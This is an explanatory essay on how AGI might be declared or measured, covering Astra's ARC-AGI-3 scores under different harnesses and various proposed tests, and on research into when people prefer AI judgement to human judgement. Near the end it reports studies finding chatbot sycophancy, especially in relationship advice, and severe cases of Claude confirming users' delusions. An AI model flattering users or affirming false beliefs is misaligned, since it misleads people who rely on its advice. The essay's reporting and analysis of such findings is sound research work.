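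Later that month Elon Musk went further by announcing that superintelligence had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. He was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that an Anthropic researcher had just claimed to have proved together with Claude. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the proof is correct, LeCun's objection stands, because Musk was inferring a general ability from one kind of work, as people once did from chess. But LeCun's example doesn't refute a claim that is only about mathematics or other intellectual work, and Musk didn't specify whether his claim was limited in that way.

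### Two scores for the same model

On the day of the launch, Brockman announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a test of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and reports that humans can solve every game.

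ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories so that the model could continue to use them.

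| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's score depends heavily on how much it reasons when it is tested with the Standard harness, and a little reasoning is apparently worse than none. The amount of reasoning makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Anyone judging whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games therefore has to decide which harness is fair.

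ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it gives every model the same interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, who can remember why they made their last move without writing it down. It is also more relevant to buyers, since an insurer that can get the model with its memory features has little reason to care how it performs without them.

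The lower score doesn't clearly put Astra below human level either. Humans can solve all of the games, but a typical person might also have failed some of them. ARC Prize makes a more direct comparison by counting actions, using the median among people who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, and now accepts that Astra has overtaken them on this measure. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", in a statement that OpenAI published with the launch.

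The choice of harness also affects how large the advance over earlier models looks. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects TNW's own launch coverage, gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison. That is still an eightfold increase. OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reports results from OpenAI's own harness, which retained Sol's reasoning and condensed long histories. With that harness, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

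ARC Prize also tried Astra with a third harness, which let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. The people in the original trials had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. But people use tools at work too, so an employer would probably want to compare an AI using its tools with an assessor using a calculator and a database.

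None of this persuaded ARC Prize that Astra was AGI. When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside the test. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize now plans a harder test, perhaps of open-ended innovation. Raising the standard this way is fair, since ARC Prize gave its warning before anyone had met the old one. But if it keeps designing each new test around what the latest models can't do, its tests will keep showing a gap between AI and people as long as any gap exists, however small.

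### How researchers replied

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat [his] hat" if Astra didn't fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. He was responding to the idea that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, which one such failure would refute. He also doubted that any single test of AGI could exist, because "general" covers so much.

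Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, objected that nobody had defined the claim well enough to test it. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify who decides which work is economically valuable, and it favours such work over care or ethical judgement. OpenAI has also described AGI as "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what tasks and with what tools. She concluded that Astra has not achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But the lack of a definition is an equally strong objection to saying that Astra falls short, so it would be more consistent to conclude that the question has no answer yet.

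In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, assesses Astra against tests that others had already proposed. It finds that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test is generally accepted. The many proposed tests range from Turing's imitation game and Nilsson's employment test to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and nobody has evaluated Astra on all of them. Its results so far are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Yet Forlini reports that Brockman saw computer use as the possible start of the AGI era.

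The AGI Society also warned against giving Astra credit for another system's work. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI published a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The internal model's proof would count under a survey question about what machines can "collectively" do, but a claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on what Astra itself can do.

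### Tests, bets and votes

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage for a bet about AI in 2027. They include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. An advantage of this rule is that a critic and an optimist accepted it in advance. It still depends on judges, because somebody has to decide whether a book deserves a Pulitzer Prize. It also sets a standard that hardly any human could meet.

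Metaculus, a forecasting website, relies more on standard tests. Its question about the first general AI system requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and sound to try to expose it as a machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. A separate question about "weakly general" AI uses easier conditions, including a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game, and doesn't require a robot.

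These criteria produce a definite date, but as with any definition that requires every task, that date depends on the hardest one. The question would stay open until a robot could build the model car, even if AI had already taken over most office work. A system might also meet every condition and still be unable to settle an insurance claim, because none of the conditions covers that kind of work. Somebody also has to run the tests, and developers may lose interest in exams and programming problems that their models mastered long ago, or never bother to have a robot build the car.

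The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asks instead whether most members of its panel will agree that AGI exists. Members can weigh the evidence as a whole, so no single missing ability can delay the result. The question resembles Brockman's remark about most people's thresholds, but it specifies whose thresholds count. The institute's panel would decide by vote, as the expert panel in Microsoft's contract would have done. But no company has to declare AGI first, and no payments between companies depend on the answer.

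If the share of a panel who agree that AGI has arrived rises from 49% in one survey to 51% in the next, a majority vote places the arrival between the two, although only a few people changed their minds. Replacing some of the members could have the same effect without anyone changing their mind. Members might also wait for respected colleagues to commit themselves and then all switch at once, which would delay the date and make a gradual change look abrupt. The vote is therefore a good measure of when experts recognise AGI, but not of when AI acquired the abilities.

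AI Impacts' latest survey gives a date of 2042 for HLMI, but this is not a forecast of when a robot will build a model car or when a panel will change its mind. Anyone who quotes a date for AGI should therefore also quote the rule for deciding that it has arrived.

OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that don't mention AGI. In an essay published for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, it argued that there should be limits on how far AI can surpass people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI considers perplexity the most promising basis for the thresholds, along with other evaluations, and calls it the closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

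perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i before seeing it. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) If a model gave every word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, so it has no natural boundary, and regulators would have to choose thresholds much as they choose speed limits. Comparing companies would be fair only if they all used the same text, kept it out of their training data and corrected for differences in how their models divide up words. Perplexity also doesn't determine which jobs a model can do, since two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in how well they can operate a computer or settle a claim.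 OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which regulators could investigate without deciding whether the models are at human level.

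## When people prefer AI judgement to human judgement

Suppose a car insurer lets every customer choose whether its software or a human assessor estimates their repairs. Customers don't need a definition of AGI to make this choice. If 20% choose the software in the first year and 80% do some years later, the year in which the share passes 50% looks like a good candidate for a milestone, because no company or panel has to declare it.

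But that year may be far from the year of parity. Most customers could keep choosing the assessor long after the software became more accurate if they distrust machines. They could also switch while the software is still less accurate, if it answers in a minute and the assessor takes a week. Some might choose the software only because they would rather not explain an embarrassing accident to a person. To find out what people think of AI's judgement itself, researchers have to keep price, speed and privacy the same and vary only whether a person or an AI makes the judgement.

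### Seeing a machine make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They saw details of past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each applicant's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

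A quarter of the participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result after each one. Another quarter made 15 predictions themselves, another saw both their own results and the model's, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more applicants would depend on their own predictions or the model's. Each prediction within five percentiles of the true result earned $1.

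Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own predictions. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had skipped the first stage and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. Participants' confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 without practice and 2.47 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

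Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. Participants had read that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, and then saw it miss by about 23 percentiles on average. Their own predictions missed by about 27, so they might not have noticed that the model was better. The difference was easier to notice in two later experiments, in which people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers and made errors about twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it. Among participants who had seen the model do better than they did, this effect was not statistically significant in the first airline experiment, which had 410 participants, but it was in a repeat with 1,036.

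People who had seen the model's results were on average about equally confident in the model and in the human, but most of them bet on the human. This suggests that a machine has to seem clearly better than a human before people hand over a decision.

In the last experiment, participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's. Seeing the model's results put them off here too, but overall they seemed more willing to bet on it than people choosing between the model's predictions and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues are cautious about comparing separate experiments, but suggest that aversion may be strongest among people whose forecasts the algorithm would replace. If so, the insurer's assessors would resist the software more than a manager would when choosing between the software and the assessors. How soon the software replaced the assessors would then depend partly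 on whether they or the manager made the decision.

### The same advice with different labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then had a chance to revise. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

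In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound less than the truth. Someone who changed their guess from 143 to 152 after seeing the advice had moved nine of the 20 pounds towards it, giving the advice a weight of 45%. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because a simple algorithm had averaged other people's guesses.

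| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 30% | 45% |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| Predicting whether someone would like a possible date | 286 | 26% | 38% |
| Guessing a person's weight (mostly students) | 102 | 35% | 50% |

Because everyone doing a task received the same advice, only the label can explain these differences. People in another group could pick their adviser, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight.

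The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's experiments who had not seen any results also chose the model more often than the human. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. People are generally reluctant to give up their own opinion, whether the adviser is a machine or a person.

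Expertise also weakened the preference. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Ignoring the advice can still be sensible when an expert has information the software lacks, as an experienced car assessor may.

The dating result seems to conflict with other research. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite evidence that people hesitate to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective, and Logg and colleagues mention studies in which people relied more on friends than on software to recommend books, films and jokes. But participants in the dating experiment were predicting what a stranger would think, and someone can trust an algorithm to predict other people's tastes without wanting it to choose their own partner.

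### Medical care at equal accuracy

The desire for individual attention seems especially strong in medicine. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use care from an AI provider than from a comparable human, and would pay less for it. The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is special about a patient's case. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when AI only supported a human's decision, or when the patient was someone else.

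In three of the experiments, participants compared a human provider with a second provider that was equally accurate, slightly better or much better. The second provider was human for some participants and AI for others. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where answers above 4 favoured the second provider. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the results for AI.

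| Service | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Assessing a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

When the two providers were equally accurate, the average answer was at or below 4. When AI was more accurate, people preferred it in all three cases, although less strongly than they preferred a better human to a worse one. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge agreed that accuracy can outweigh the dislike of AI and said they had never claimed otherwise.

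They also pointed to an experiment in which people traded off the type of provider, accuracy and cost. The type of provider mattered most, accuracy was a close second, and cost was far behind. Accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, so it wouldn't take a vast improvement to overcome the average person's reluctance. Preferences also varied widely, with participants valuing a machine provider at −30 on average, with a standard deviation of 52. If these values followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have preferred the machine at equal accuracy and cost.

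The average patient starts to prefer AI some time after parity, when AI has built up a lead in accuracy that patients know about. They may not hear about the lead for years, because hospitals rarely tell patients exactly how accurate each provider is, as the experiments did.

Some of the resistance may also come from a mistaken belief about doctors. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people are put off by not understanding how an algorithm decides, but wrongly think they understand how a doctor does. If patients realised how little they know about the doctor's reasoning, the algorithm might seem less strange.

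Patients' willingness to follow AI's advice also depends on what the advice is. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* reports five studies in which people were less willing to follow AI's advice when it told them they didn't need medical care. This would limit how much work AI could take over from doctors, because a screening tool saves the most time when healthy people believe it and stay at home.

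### When the task seems personal

The need for individual attention may explain results outside medicine too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. According to its theory, people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and they don't think the task requires attention to the individual. On average, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise.

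These differences are moderate. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time when both conditions held, and about 36% of the time otherwise. In both cases, many people have the opposite preference from the average.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large sets of data, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says that people want a recruiter or doctor who can see them as distinct from others. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders, not the participants, rated the tasks in each study on the two conditions. The analysis therefore shows that the theory sorts tasks well, but it is less direct evidence of what individual participants were thinking.

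If the theory is right, people would come to prefer better AI on impersonal tasks first. A customer may not care whether anyone understands her as a person when software estimates the cost of a new bumper, but she may care a great deal when it assesses whether she lied about the accident. The second condition could change too. Longoni's participants stopped resisting AI when the researchers described its care as personalised, so software that draws on a patient's whole history might eventually seem more attentive than a doctor who has only ten minutes for the appointment.

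The theory fits decisions about people at work less well. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), hiring without human review received an average rating of 2.73, below spiritual guidance at 3.03 and the diagnosis of mental health conditions at 3.10. But using AI to evaluate employees and decide on promotions received 3.64, more than a car with no human on board at 3.43. Hiring and promotion both require judging an individual, so the theory seems to predict similar reactions. Only the question about hiring included the words "without human review", which may explain part of the difference.

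*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. Reactions were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. Among types of AI, people reacted most negatively to those with a body, such as robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found the opposite, with people more favourable to robots than to algorithms without a body. The two analyses may have included different kinds of robots or measured different reactions. Until this conflict is resolved, it would be unwise to predict whether customers would rather have a robot or an app inspect their cars.

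### Blind ratings, known sources and real choices

People can prefer AI's work to a human's and still trust humans more. When 300 people rated medical advice without knowing who had written it, they found the AI's answers more trustworthy, valid and satisfying than the doctors', according to Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025). But in the two national surveys described in The University Network's *Most Patients Trust Doctors Over AI, but Welcome Cancer-Detecting Tech*, Americans overwhelmingly trusted doctors more than AI for health decisions. These results are compatible because only the survey respondents were judging the source of the advice.

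Suppose customers rate the insurer's letters out of ten. Without knowing the source, they give the software's letters 7 and the clerks' letters 6. When they know the source, they give the software 5.5 and the clerks 6.5. The software writes better letters by the customers' own standards, but most customers would ask for a clerk. Replacing the clerks will raise satisfaction if the insurer doesn't say who writes the letters, but lower it if the law requires disclosure. A disclosure rule could therefore move the date when people "prefer AI" by years, with no change in the software.

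Blind ratings by patients also have a serious weakness, because they measure how convincing the advice is, which may have little to do with whether it would make the patients better. The 300 raters preferred the AI's medical advice even when it was wrong, and the researchers warned that a fluent and confident tone can hide errors. Expert graders, like those GDPval uses, should be harder to mislead.

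People's stated preferences can also differ from their choices. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found a stronger preference for AI in stated attitudes than in behaviour. Zehnle and colleagues found that the effects were smaller in more realistic studies. Both results suggest that surveys exaggerate how much people care about the difference between AI and humans. Someone who tells a pollster that she would never take medical advice from a machine may still ask a chatbot about a rash if she would otherwise have to wait until Monday to see a doctor.

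There is a similar gap at work between what people want and what they use. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), American workers were positive about automating 46.1% of their own tasks, even after considering job losses and whether they enjoyed the work. But the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation on average accounted for only 1.26% of Claude usage in December 2024 and January 2025. Some of those occupations may employ few people or involve work that a chatbot couldn't help with at the time, so the figure doesn't show that workers were insincere. It does show that we can't infer people's preferences from usage figures, or their usage from their preferences.

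### Jobs that Americans would not automate

In 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School studied how much resistance to AI would remain if it were better than people. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that 2,357 American adults rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that outperformed people in the job at a lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Support for AI that only assists workers rose from 94% to nearly 96%, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026).

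Much of the resistance is therefore to the quality of AI's work, and better AI would remove it. Other objections are matters of principle and would remain however well AI performed. Friis and Riley measured these by asking how morally repugnant it would be to use AI in each job. People found it strongly repugnant in about 12% of occupations, including funeral directors, athletes and artists. On a scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91 and childcare workers 5.86, while search marketing strategists scored 2.31, according to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’*.

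The public also didn't support using AI in many jobs that didn't provoke strong repugnance, such as baker and nuclear reactor operator. It is harder to know what would change people's minds about these jobs. Perhaps they doubted that AI would be better, or thought it was too risky to test this in a nuclear power station.

The survey gives a better picture of the whole labour market than of any single job. Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) gives the total as 23,570 ratings, which is ten per person and only about 25 per occupation. The percentages are shares of job titles, not workers. The survey didn't ask people about automating their own occupation, and Riley warns that they may become less comfortable once automation starts.

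Imagining better AI also doesn't fully separate the two kinds of objection. A parent told that an AI nanny is "better" may not believe it, so her refusal is still about quality. A religious person may think that an AI priest cannot be better, because a priest has to be human. HLMI excludes tasks of this kind, so AI could reach it while churches, nurseries and funeral homes still employed people.

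*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, makes the same distinction about weapons. It counts people as opposed in principle if they agree, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they might kill more civilians has a different objection, which evidence of greater accuracy could answer.

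A more precise test is to ask people how much better AI would have to be. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, have registered an experiment that does this with about 1,500 American adults, using scenarios that include AI judges and autonomous weapons. They ask participants for the smallest improvement in performance, equal treatment or cost that would make them accept the AI, and check the answers with a task involving real donations. The answers can distinguish people who set a high standard, such as an AI judge that makes 30% fewer mistakes, from people who would refuse on principle at any level of performance.

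Principled objections seem to affect what people do. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, who scored people on how far they treated AI as a moral issue. A score one standard deviation higher predicted 42% less actual use of AI, up to 573 days later. The post suggests that people who keep giving new practical reasons against AI, each of which fails, are feeling and not thinking. This seems unfair to people who object on principle, since someone who opposes torture would also be unmoved by evidence that it works. But if people do present moral objections as practical ones, surveys will overestimate how much resistance better AI can remove.

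AI can take over a job even when many people object. If 70% of people find AI therapists repugnant, the other 30% can still use them, and that could be enough to replace many therapists. The majority's objection matters more when people have to decide together, as a congregation does when it chooses a priest, or when the majority passes a law against it.

### Keeping a person in charge

People are much more comfortable with AI as an assistant than as a replacement. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that patients accept AI more readily when it performs well and a clinician oversees it. Longoni likewise found that resistance disappeared when a human made the final decision.

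Such preferences protect human judgement less than one might expect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The insurer could similarly let assessors change any estimate by up to 2%. The assessors would feel in control and customers would know that a person had approved the result, but the software would determine at least 98% of every figure. Human judgement could gradually stop making a difference even if almost everyone preferred human oversight at every stage of the handover.

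### Whether experience changes people's minds

Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion to AI had declined over two decades of research and was close to zero in the most recent years. The decline was clearest in judgements of AI's competence. If familiarity caused the decline, we could expect preferences to keep moving towards AI as more people use it.

However, the studies in different years involved different people, tasks and machines. Participants may have become more positive as a sensible response to better AI, not because they were more familiar with it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people as they used the same system. The study by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues followed people's behaviour over time, but it tested whether moral views predict use, not whether use changes moral views.

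Short experiments have found both increases and decreases in trust. In the surveys that The University Network describes, trust rose after people saw an example of an AI tool that helps detect early signs of cervical cancer. In Dietvorst's experiments, watching a model make predictions reduced trust. One difference is that Dietvorst's participants learned the true answer after every prediction, so they saw every mistake, whereas people who read about a promising tool see none.

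In everyday use, people often can't tell whether an AI's advice was correct. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about a headache and feels better the next day doesn't learn whether the advice was right, because most headaches go away anyway. Familiarity could therefore increase trust even if the advice is poor. When mistakes are visible, people should be slower to trust AI, but they should have better reasons when they do.

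People sometimes keep using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues introduced their theory with the example of a driver who loses faith in a satellite navigation system after one bad route, but Dietvorst and Bartels note that over a billion people use Google Maps. Drivers keep using it despite its mistakes, presumably because the alternative is a paper map or their own sense of direction. They also have years to discover that ignoring the directions usually makes the journey longer, whereas a laboratory participant chooses once, after 15 predictions.

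### When relying on AI makes sense

A preference for AI can be a mistake, just as a preference for humans can. Suppose two people estimate the same quantity, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The most accurate combination gives the adviser's estimate a weight of

e₁² / (e₁² + e₂²)

where e₁ is the typical size of your own error and e₂ is the typical size of the adviser's. If you are equally accurate, the weight is 50%. If the adviser's errors are half as large as yours, it is 80%. If you both tend to make the same mistakes, the better estimate deserves even more weight.

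By this standard, the people in Logg's experiments did not rely on algorithms too much. In the first experiment, they gave nearly perfect advice a weight of 45%, and a higher weight would have made them more accurate. "Algorithm appreciation" in these experiments meant that people discounted good advice less when they thought it came from an algorithm.

Overreliance is giving AI more weight than its accuracy on the case at hand justifies. Suppose the insurer's software judges 90% of claims correctly and an assessor 80%. Following the software on every claim is better than following the assessor on every claim. But suppose one claim in ten involves a vintage car, and the software gets only 40% of those right while the assessor still gets 80%. Following the assessor on vintage cars and the software on everything else would get 94% of claims right. A manager who trusts the software with vintage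 cars because of its high average is relying on it too much.

To avoid this, the manager needs separate results for different kinds of claim. Patients are in a harder position, because they usually have no such results and, like the 300 raters, may not be able to recognise bad advice. Relying on AI can still make sense for them if independent tests show it does well on cases like theirs. But if they rely on it because it sounds confident, they will trust it just as much when it is wrong.

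## How gradual replacement would change daily life

Suppose a landlord keeps $600 of a tenant's deposit because of a stain on the carpet, and the tenant thinks the stain was there when she moved in. A few years ago she would have asked her sister, who has rented for longer, and perhaps a tenants' advice centre. Now she describes the dispute to a chatbot and asks her sister whether the answer sounds right. In her next dispute, she sends the letter the chatbot drafts without showing it to anyone. Eventually an AI agent may read the landlord's email, dispute the deduction and accept an offer of $400 before she hears about the problem.

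Someone who hands over household judgements to AI in stages is unlikely to notice a turning point. Institutions go through similar stages, but a regulator or malpractice insurer can tell them to stop at one, whereas households have no such outside check.

The tenant gains a lot from the change. An adviser might charge $150 and have no appointments for two weeks, while the chatbot answers in her own language within a minute, even at night. Suppose she has a 30% chance of getting the $600 back on her own, 50% with the chatbot's help, and 60% if an adviser also checks the letter. The chatbot raises the amount she can expect to recover from $180 to $300 for almost nothing. The adviser would add only $60, less than the $150 fee.

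With these numbers, the adviser is worth paying only if the dispute is about more than $1,500. This threshold rises as chatbots improve, as does the one for the insurer's reviews. People can therefore have good reasons to stop getting a second opinion, first on small matters and then on larger ones, even though it would still have helped.

Some of what the tenant loses is harder to measure. Her sister might remember that she spilled coffee on that carpet in March, whereas the chatbot has only the information she gives it. Asking another chatbot is a weaker check than asking another person, because the two chatbots may make the same mistakes. Her sister's opinion is less useful as a check if it came from the same chatbot. An adviser who misses a legal deadline may lose clients or have to pay compensation, but the tenant will probably struggle to hold anyone responsible if the chatbot gets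 the deadline wrong.

AI advice doesn't always replace advice from a person. Some people told Anthropic's Claude that they were asking AI because they couldn't afford professional help, according to a University of Michigan article. Without AI, they might get no advice at all.

### Asking for advice and asking for finished work

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people use a chatbot. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Messages unrelated to work grew from 238 million a day in June 2024 to 1.9 billion a day a year later. Their share of all messages rose from 53% to 73%. These figures cover only consumer accounts, so they leave out much of the use inside companies.

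A language model sorted a sample of messages into three kinds. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, such as what to look for in a health plan. "Doing" means requesting a finished product, such as an email or a piece of code. "Expressing" covers messages that seek neither.

| Messages | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, over the whole period studied | 49% | 40% | 11% |
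| All, late June 2025 | 51.6% | 34.6% | 13.8% |
| Work-related only | 35% | 56% | 9% |

Asking and doing had equal shares in July 2024, so asking grew faster over the following year. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to request finished work ("doing") when they use ChatGPT for their jobs as when they use it for anything else, and that asking is still the largest category outside work. This comparison is between two kinds of use, so it doesn't show the change over time that the title suggests.

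Neither category shows how many decisions users hand over to the chatbot. The asking category includes both a question about who was president after Lincoln and a woman's question about whether to leave her husband. A request for finished work can also hand over a decision. If a tenant asks for a letter to her landlord and sends it unread, the chatbot has decided what she will demand, how angry she will sound and whether she will threaten to go to court. About two-thirds of the writing requests in the ChatGPT data are for changes to text the user supplied, which leaves more of the judgement with the user.

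Anthropic came closer to counting decisions in a study of conversations from March and April 2026. In a sample of 639,000 conversations, it found about 38,000, or 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, excluding requests for general information. The most common subjects were health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Some users asked about medication doses or caring for a baby.

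Nobody knows how many personal decisions these people made without Claude, so the 6% could be a small or a large share of the total. The figure also doesn't measure what they did with the answers. In the same study, an automatic classifier checked for sycophancy, such as giving way too easily or praising a bad idea. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. A tenant who wants to hear that her landlord is dishonest may be better off asking her sister, although her sister could be sycophantic too.

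### Conversations in which people give up their judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to try to measure how often people give up too much of their own judgement to AI. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

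Following advice or losing a skill does not by itself mean that a person's judgement has been replaced. Patients are usually sensible to defer to doctors. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost nothing she needs to live by her values.

The researchers could rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. They used Claude itself to rate each conversation. In severe cases, Claude confirmed delusions about government plots, or users let it make moral judgements or most of their decisions for them. The rates below come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

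| Level | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that it actually happened | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 involving beliefs every day. The risk is much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

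Most users willingly asked Claude questions like "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answers with little resistance. Some had Claude write dozens of messages to a romantic interest and sent them word for word. A few later said things like "it wasn't me" and regretted sending them.

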